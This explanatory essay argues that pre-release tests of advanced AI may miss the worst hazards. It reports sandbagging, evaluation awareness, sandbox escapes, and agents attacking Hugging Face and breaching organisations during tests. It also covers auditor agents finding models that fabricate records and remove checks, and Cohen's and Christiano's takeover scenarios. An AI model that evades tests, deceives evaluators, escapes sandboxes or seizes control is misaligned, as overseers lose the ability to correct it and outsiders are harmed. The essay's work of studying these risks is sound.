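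Repair speed matters because a fault does more damage as people depend on more copies of the faulty thing. If the number in use doubles every d years and a repair takes r years, the number with the fault grows by a factor of 2^(r/d) before the repair arrives. If the number doubles every six months and a repair takes a year, the factor is four. The Atlas programme grew faster than its engineers could learn. According to the U.S. Space Force, the Air Force had accepted 132 Atlas launchers by the end of 1962, along with 54 launchers for another new missile, Titan I. The Atlas F explosions came in 1963 and 1964, after every silo was in place. The Air Force retired both missiles in 1965.

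## Why tests of advanced AI may not show the danger

Trial and repair works badly when the first failure is very large, so developers try to find a model's worst faults before they release it. Premise 2 is that they cannot do this for the worst hazards. People can use a model in more ways than anyone can sample, some abilities appear only when somebody gives the model better tools or instructions, and some models recognise when they are being tested. More time and money reduce the first two problems, but models have so far become better at recognising tests as they improve.

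### Too many situations to sample

A drug trial supports conclusions about future patients because the volunteers resemble them. AI developers cannot draw a representative sample of future uses, because users invent new ones after release and some users search for inputs that make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, concedes that nobody can put a model in every environment it might meet, so the company relies on more constrained substitutes.

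OpenAI disclosed one failure that came from a harmless instruction. A user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover automatic notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. A tester checking whether the agent would disable alerts would probably not have thought to try that instruction.

Developers can also replay real work. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model through a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks, where it set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Even if it had completed 54,000 tasks without a failure, the rule of 3/n would only put its failure rate below about 1 in 18,000. If users gave it ten million tasks a day, it could still fail more than 500 times a day. The rule also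 assumes that future tasks resemble those in the sample.

Many tests only weakly resemble real use, because the tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent would do. In their example, the tester tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent inside a real company would instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant it was being replaced, and it would act by running commands.

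Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether the answers apply in other settings. OpenAI also runs tests in which an agent works in a realistic simulated workplace, and the two researchers' objection is weaker against these.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A model may fail an evaluation despite having the ability being tested, because its instructions or tools were poor or it had too little time. An AI agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, called a *scaffold*, that lets the model search files, run code, keep notes and try again. After a model's release, people can get better results from it by writing a better scaffold or paying for more computation on each task. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, points out that rules based on the scale of computation miss agents whose abilities come mainly from computation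 during use.

Anthropic's biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to separate a model from its tools. In the trials, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams of experts had 16 hours to work on a difficult project with the model. In one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic thought might be due to the product and its tools. Someone who fixed those problems might get further with the same model.

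Different testers can also reach different conclusions. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on one set of tasks and slightly better on a harder set. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This is plausible but unproven, because the evaluators set different tasks and may have differed in how well they brought out the model's abilities, which could also explain the conflicting results.

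A model could sandbag without having a sinister goal. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers several explanations: people might instruct a model to underperform, or the model might do so to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. In each case, the developer would underestimate what the model can do.

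### The dilemma of a capable agent

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that *long-term planning agents* might defeat a safety test even if developers could sample every use and bring out every ability. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to do more for a given goal over a long period. An example would be a system trained to maximise a company's profits over ten years.

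Cohen and his colleagues reason from incentives. If an agent's objective is to maximise its reward, and people sometimes withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to stop people from interfering. Cohen set out the assumptions behind this in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and explained them in 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
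2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by interfering with the way the reward reaches it.
4. It can experiment with such interference without great cost.
5. Some course of action would let it take over the infrastructure that people depend on, and it can expect to succeed.

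If all five hold, Cohen concludes, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control and set its own reward to the maximum. It would then keep using resources indefinitely to make an interruption less likely, because the chance of one never falls to zero.

The third assumption is the most disputable. Rewards can shape an agent during training without becoming the thing it pursues, much as evolution shaped people who do not try to have as many children as possible. Cohen grants that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they chose. He thinks capable reinforcement learners are different because an open-minded search for whatever brings reward would make them perform well in a complicated world. That is an argument about which agents training will favour, and nobody has yet built an agent capable enough to settle it. Cohen also accepts that some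 long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but he argues that nobody knows how to make one on purpose.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent that could escape human control would do so. If the test gives the agent a real chance to escape, a badly disposed agent will take it, and the developer will learn the answer too late. If the agent knows it has no such chance, a badly disposed agent will behave well because it has to pass the test to be released. A well-disposed agent will also behave well, so the developer cannot tell which kind it has.

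Researchers could test an agent by giving it a fake escape route that it believes is real. Cohen agrees that this works on an agent that cannot detect the trick, but he expects it to fail without warning on the first agent that can. By then, researchers might have published hundreds of papers showing that the method works, and none of that evidence would apply to the new agent.

Cohen and his colleagues therefore conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

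The dilemma does not arise for an agent too weak to escape, because developers can safely give it every opportunity to try. For stronger agents, the dilemma concerns what they would do, so developers could in principle measure what an agent can do and stop before it is able to escape, provided it does not deliberately underperform. The dilemma should also not apply to a planning agent that Cohen has designed. This agent works in a sealed room and seeks only rewards it receives before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from affecting the world outside. Cohen thinks people could build it, though businesses would find it inconvenient.

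It is also unclear how well the definition fits current AI models. In 2024 Cohen described language models as weak reinforcement learners that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has contributed more to progress since then, so the models are now closer to the kind of agent he had in mind.

### When a model recognises the test

How often a test is uninformative depends partly on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The best recent measurements come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In November 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of one model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) sets out the figures from the model's system card. An investigator used tools for reading the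 model's internal states to review transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

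These figures come from audits, so they do not show how often the models suspect they are being tested in ordinary use. As cheema complains, they also do not show whether the suspicion made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

Models often give no written sign that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises figures from an Anthropic system card. In 6.5 per cent of turns, the internal readings suggested that the model was aware of being tested, but it did not mention this. The model mentioned a test in 1.1 per cent of turns, and in most of those the internal readings showed nothing clear. Testers who only read what the model writes would therefore miss most of the detected cases, and testers who only use the internal readings would miss some too. The true rate could be higher than either method suggests.

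Other companies' models show the same trend. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

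Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and experiments have given conflicting results about its effect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with the evaluation company Apollo Research. The researchers counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

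OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. The accompanying paper found evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being tested. The study therefore could not establish how much of the improvement would remain when the models did not suspect a test. It also did not show that models were scheming in ordinary use, and OpenAI had no evidence that its released models could suddenly begin to scheme in seriously harmful ways.

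An experiment in November 2026 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

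Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6. The company's account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may therefore behave worse when it does not suspect a test. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model notices malicious requests, in which case this suspicion would also protect people in real use.

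In a study that OpenAI published on 3 November 2026, all six models tested were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar real situations, the reverse of what many people fear. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen matched the test with situations from anonymised records of real programming work. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

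The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it inferred instead that it was meant to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

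These studies show that evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction, which makes it hard to correct for. None of them found a model hiding a plan to escape. A firm believer in the dilemma could answer that a capable agent would hide such a plan well. If a model behaves the same when researchers suppress its recognition of tests, that should count against this answer.

### When the test does the harm

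Some tests of AI agents have already harmed outsiders. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* compares these incidents with the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test.

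These incidents support only part of Cohen and his colleagues' argument. The Anthropic models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and there is no sign that they meant to put themselves beyond human control. But ordinary mistakes made the tests dangerous long before any agent could do what Cohen and his colleagues fear. Testers who want a realistic measure of hacking skill have a reason to give the agent realistic access, which makes mistakes more harmful. As with the bomb test at Bikini, the tests harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

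Developers have since tested whether newer models stay within bounds. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. A model could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. In a test OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-6 Astra never left its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol left it in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without safeguards.

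Both results suggest that the companies repaired much of a known fault. But they are hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed more suspicion of being tested than those of earlier Claude models. It may have learned to respect boundaries, to recognise temptations planted by testers, or both.

### Why AI may be unusually testable

Developers can rerun exact copies of an AI model, whereas a bomb can explode only once and an escaped virus cannot be returned to its flask. They can also change one word of the situation to see what difference it makes. The model will not remember earlier attempts unless somebody gives it a record of them. Testers can also save copies at several stages of training to see when a behaviour first appeared.

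Researchers can train a copy of a model to have a deliberate fault and check whether their methods find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three teams had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and did not find it. This is a good reason to give testers that access. But the teams knew that something was wrong, and a fault that arises by accident may be harder to recognise than one that researchers chose.

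Planted faults also help researchers study sandbagging. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good answers often restored the full ability without the password. The method was less reliable when the researchers lacked good answers to train on, which will be common once models can do things that people cannot.

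Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar evidence to argue that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". It draws on the company's experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, so its conclusion does not depend only on how a finished model behaves in a test. One limit the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

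Automated testers can search for faults that random sampling would miss. OpenAI gives AI "auditor agents" large amounts of computation and lets them change a task, watch how the model responds and try again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not sample real use at random, so developers cannot infer a failure rate when it finds nothing.

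Outsiders are beginning to get some of the same access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each evaluation needs, they will receive resources such as unfinished models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged. OpenAI may ask the evaluators to leave confidential evidence out of the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

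### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate too low for them to observe. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so testers can calculate that a prompt would produce a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts without running it that many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used these probabilities to predict how likely the worst prompt would be to produce a dangerous answer after release, when users send far more prompts than testers do.

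The researchers first estimated the probability p that each prompt in a limited sample would produce the dangerous behaviour, and converted it into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For the highest scores, plotting the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above s against s gives a nearly straight, downward-sloping line. Extending the line to the point where the share is 1/n gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts. If testers have tried 1,000 prompts and expect users to send a million, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in a million should exceed.

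Jones and his colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, well beyond what the rule of 3/n allows. But the forecast is sound only if future prompts come from the same population as the sample. Attackers who search for prompts that cause bad behaviour break that assumption, and so does a model that behaves differently once it detects real use.

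### Tests for a model that may act strategically

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to analyse that last case in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They imagine a company that gives a new coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never produces deliberately insecure code during the tests. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned. The analysis assumes only that the assistant behaves as if it reasoned strategically, not that it has desires or consciousness.

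A company might run 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1 per cent of the time, it would pass all the tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so passing would be excellent evidence of safety. But if a misaligned assistant recognised every test, it would pass them all and misbehave afterwards. Passing would then leave the chance of misalignment at 50 per cent, however many tests the company added.

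Now suppose that the assistant cannot tell tests from real use at all. It has to misbehave with the same probability p in both. If it gains one point each time it writes insecure code in real use, and nothing otherwise, its expected gain is

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

This is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the expected amount of insecure code after release. It is largest when p = 1/1001. The assistant then has about a 37 per cent chance of passing, and it writes insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses. The tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and limit how often the rest misbehave. By the same formula, an assistant that valued writing secure code in real use even a thousandth as much as writing insecure code would never misbehave.

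The answer changes again if the assistant sometimes sees an unmistakable clue about whether it is being tested. If real use often contains such clues, a misaligned assistant can pass every test by behaving well until it sees one, and adding tests will not help. If the clues appear mostly in tests, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant may misbehave in a test that happens to contain none and get caught. On this model, a developer may gain more by removing unmistakable signs of real use than by adding tests. Hsu and Arnesen found that models sometimes mention being tested during real work, which suggests that they still mistake real use for tests and tests for real use.

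Kovařík and his colleagues call their models simplified illustrations. A real assistant might do harm that the company fails to notice or mistakes for an honest error, and even a very large set of tests would not deter such harm. The researchers also acknowledge the view that testing will become useless for AI far more capable than people, so that work on better tests creates a false sense of safety. They think the evidence for this view is far from conclusive.

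Their analysis covers an agent that is unsure whether it is being tested, while the dilemma considers only agents that are fooled or certain. An unsure agent has a reason to behave well in real use too. How reassuring this is depends on the hazard. A company can tolerate a 37 per cent chance of releasing an assistant that writes ten pieces of insecure code, because programmers can find and repair them. The same chance would be intolerable if one act of misbehaviour could end human control.

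### Which AI hazards are testable today

Developers can test for many everyday faults, such as wrong answers and insecure code, because they can check the output and a mistake in the test does little harm. They can also show that a model has dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.2 to rediscover 1,829 software flaws that were already public, and it found 89.6 per cent of them. Dangerous biological abilities can be tested only partly, because nobody will let a team build the worst thing it has designed, so graders have to judge the plans instead. In both hacking and biology, a model's success is firm evidence that it has an ability, but its failure is good evidence that it lacks the ability only if the testers tried hard to bring it out.

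Developers can also partly test how today's agents behave at work. They can compare models and check whether a known fault has become rarer, though the exact failure rate in real use remains uncertain. They can estimate the risk of rare failures if future use resembles the sample they tested and the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Nobody can now test whether an agent able to escape human control would take a real chance to do so. Loss of control could also happen more slowly, as companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI. No test of a model could measure that risk, because it depends mostly on what people do. Premise 2 is therefore true of loss of control. Evidence from inside models and from copies with planted faults can still reduce the uncertainty. Testers can also safely learn a good deal from agents that are too weak to escape, but they have no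 reliable way to recognise when an agent becomes able to escape.

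## If the first serious failure cannot be undone

Developers may not learn that an AI agent can escape human control until one does. If nobody can then regain control, it is too late to act on what they learned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in general terms in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. He argued that people cannot handle such risks by trial and error, because the error would leave nobody able to learn from it. Instead, he argued, they must foresee a danger that has never occurred and pay to prevent it. He counted the first atomic test as the first human-made existential risk, because people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

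Bostrom's claim is almost true by definition. It rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but people might still learn enough from tests and smaller failures beforehand. Anyone who thinks this won't work for AI has to explain why the earlier evidence would be a poor guide to the decisive case.

### The argument from before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California offer an explanation in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns methods of *alignment*, which means making an AI pursue what its developers intend. They call the time when AI is too weak to overpower people "Before" and the time when it could do so "After". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

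- People can safely test alignment methods only Before.
- The methods have to work After.
- The two situations differ in ways that affect how an AI behaves.
- The first real trial of the methods therefore comes After, when a failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third premise by supposing that you are thinking of making Bob, a co-worker, dictator of your country. You first test him by making him mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople are watching, and if Bob abuses his power they can beat him up and refuse him the real job. He also has no army to intimidate a parliament. His good behaviour in the town is therefore weak evidence of how he would run the country. This resembles the dilemma of testing a capable agent, except that Bob need not be hiding anything, because he may sincerely intend to govern well and change his mind once he commands an army.

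An AI could change more than Bob as it becomes more capable, and it might build successors that work differently inside. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether researchers could read an AI's internal states and give it a simulated chance to take over. To apply the results to a stronger AI, researchers would need a theory of how those states change with capability, and they could not check that theory until everyone's lives depended on it.

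Their other example involves a theory with excellent evidence. Aliens offer people great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws of motion, which accurately predict almost everything they can observe, and they ask a regulator for permission to launch. The laws fail at speeds close to that of light. For a spacecraft travelling at 10 kilometres a second, they give the kinetic energy to within one part in a billion. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what they predict. One of the few signs that the theory is wrong would be Mercury's orbit, which turns about a hundredth of a degree further each century than Newton's theory predicts.

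Real astronomers had trouble interpreting such hints. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he expected it, confirming Newton's theory. When he identified the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, he proposed another unknown planet, which does not exist. Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. A regulator in 1860 could not have known that Newton's theory was unable to explain Mercury's orbit as it had explained that of Uranus.

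This history supports the warning, but it also shows that a regulator who refused permission whenever an anomaly remained would block many launches that would have succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a realistic regulator probably could not tell when to refuse. Partly for this reason, they want everyone to back away from building superintelligence, instead of trusting an international coalition to build it carefully.

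They do not claim that first attempts always fail. Designers of space probes sometimes succeed the first time, but they have strong theories and a thorough understanding of their machines, which AI developers lack. In a TED talk (*a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*), Yudkowsky said that people can worry about AI without accepting his exact predictions. They need only expect the first critical attempt not to go very well, because an AI clever enough to be truly dangerous will differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

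### Small steps

The most direct objection is that the next AI may not differ very much from the last. OpenAI took this view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, and it held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly as practice for that moment. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought developers could make each one safe by learning from the one before. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), describing AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop gradually, test before use and keep adjusting. In late 2026 he was still giving reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026) disputes them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

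On this view, the first model that could overpower people might be the hundredth in a series. It would closely resemble the ninety-ninth, which developers had already studied and repaired, so the decisive trial would come after many similar ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an AI's capability may grow in small steps while the result of a rebellion changes suddenly from failure to success. A general who wins over one more officer each month gains power gradually, but at some point a coup that would have failed becomes one that would succeed. His loyalty before that point is weak evidence of what he will do afterwards. The reply is somewhat weaker if the AI cannot tell when it has reached that point, because an AI that overestimates its strength may act too early and fail.

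Sandbox-breaking fell across Anthropic's recent Mythos models, which suggests that developers can carry at least some repairs from one model to the next. But the improvement is harder to trust because the models also increasingly suspected they were being tested.

### Many defenders

The argument also assumes that some AI, or group of AIs, will become able to overpower everyone else. That may not happen, because an AI that turned against people might face thousands of other AIs as capable as itself, much as a criminal faces the police and millions of law-abiding neighbours. Any single failure would then stay limited.

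David Dalrymple, who worked on mathematical proofs of safety for a British research agency, no longer thinks the world will coordinate on using AI safely, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He thinks the crucial question is whether aligned AIs can recognise shared ideas of what is good and form defensive coalitions. His estimate of the chance of doom has fallen to 5 per cent.

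Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would get only one real trial of any plan for AIs to police one another. People could rehearse the plan with weaker systems, but the rehearsal would differ from the real case as Bob's town differs from the country. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about people. If none did, the AIs might settle their conflicts by a bargain that left people out.

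Defenders also help little if they share the fault. In July 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano: AI Could Escape Human Control Within 3 Years*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The other 500 did not prevent it. Because all these agents came from one company, the case is weak evidence about how AIs from rival companies would treat one another. Those AIs could still share faults, since rivals train their models in similar ways, and the separate programming teams in Knight and Leveson's experiment made many of the same mistakes.

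### Warning shots

The first serious failure may be recoverable. A *warning shot* is a failure small enough to survive that reveals a larger danger of the same kind. A misaligned AI might copy itself to outside computers, for example, while people could still find and delete the copies. They would then know that the danger was real, and public support for addressing it would be easier to win.

Whether such a warning comes depends on what the AI is pursuing. If it has a long-term plan and can judge its own strength, it will wait until it is likely to win. If it aims only for a high score on its current task, it has no reason to wait and will cheat as soon as cheating would raise its score. Today's models often cheat for a better score, so people can expect at least some warnings from models of this kind.

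People also have to learn the right lesson. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Soares explained that programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to something in its code. When a chatbot threatened a reporter, there was no faulty line of code for its makers to find. Developers can train a model until the threats stop, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only taught the model to hide it. If the model has learned to hide it, the repair has also removed the warning. People can fail to learn even from a clear warning, as happened with many of the nuclear false alarms that Sagan studied.

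A warning can be useful even if nobody understands its cause, because it may persuade people to stop. The laboratory accidents of 2014 did not show how risky flu experiments were, but the US government paused funding for some of them later that year.

### Whether safety measures can make things worse

If small failures are useful as warnings, a safety measure that prevents them might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, develop this into an argument against AI safety. They present it as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe.

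They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from further up could kill her. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- AI will suffer a serious safety failure. (Cappelen and his colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
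- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not add safety measures to AI. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

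*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) may be an example of chalk. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano helped to develop it at OpenAI to direct models towards what people want. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, credits RLHF with making the public release of chatbots possible, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Christiano expects the method to break down at some point as AI becomes more capable. If both are right, a safety technique helped AI to spread but will not keep more capable AI safe.

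Cappelen and his colleagues consider the objection that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, so a serious failure is not certain. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that causing damage takes none of the precision that near-perfect safety requires. They argue that help from AI would not remove the problem, because even a brief period in which the power to harm exceeded the power to protect could be disastrous.

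These are reasons to expect a failure, but they do not make one certain. If the chance of failure stays at 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is only about half of one per cent. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of never having a failure is about 81 per cent, even though some risk remains every year. The first premise therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk, which is an empirical question.

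Another reply is to limit the harm a failure does, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and his colleagues think this becomes harder as AI grows more powerful, because harm is much easier to cause than to undo. But they concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, like handles fixed to a rock face, and that climbing with handles could be a great idea. Many AI safety measures seem to do both. For example, a monitor that detects an agent breaking its rules can prevent some failures and cut others short.

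They also consider the reply that people should look beyond the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously save it. They respond that the AI case is less certain, because an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

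That response exposes the main weakness of the argument. An early, smaller failure is worth having only if it reduces the later harm. The climber returns to the ground when she falls, but after an AI failure developers still have their models and can continue from the same level of power. The early failure therefore helps only if people stop or learn something that makes the next failure less likely or less harmful. If they learn something and use it, they are adding a safety measure, which is what the argument is against. If they stop, they could have stopped before 10,000 people died. Cappelen and his colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

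The argument still gives developers a reason to be wary of measures that hide small failures without removing the cause. If training stops a model from cheating only where testers can see it, developers may trust the model with more power than they otherwise would, and the failure they eventually see will be larger.

### Christiano's lectures

Christiano centred his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, on a related warning. He runs the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. He began by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could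 stop the American military. He thought many people would probably die, but that losing human control would be terrible even if nobody did.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise a sharp break between Before and After, whereas Christiano described a conflict that escalates gradually. Training rewards high scores, so models learn ways to get them, including cheating. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A more capable model might then treat the people penalising it as obstacles, and eventually try to end their control permanently.

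Christiano used the attack on Hugging Face to show how far this has already gone. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his account, in which agents trying to score well on a security test tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. Rob Wiblin, who introduced a published version of the lectures, summarises Christiano as arguing that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, the main differences being that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

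Before the lectures, Christiano told BetaKit that such incidents had so far caused only "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible harm. He therefore thinks the warning shots have begun. They do little to reassure him, because he considers the available fixes promising but partial and thinks developers may need to slow down or stop.

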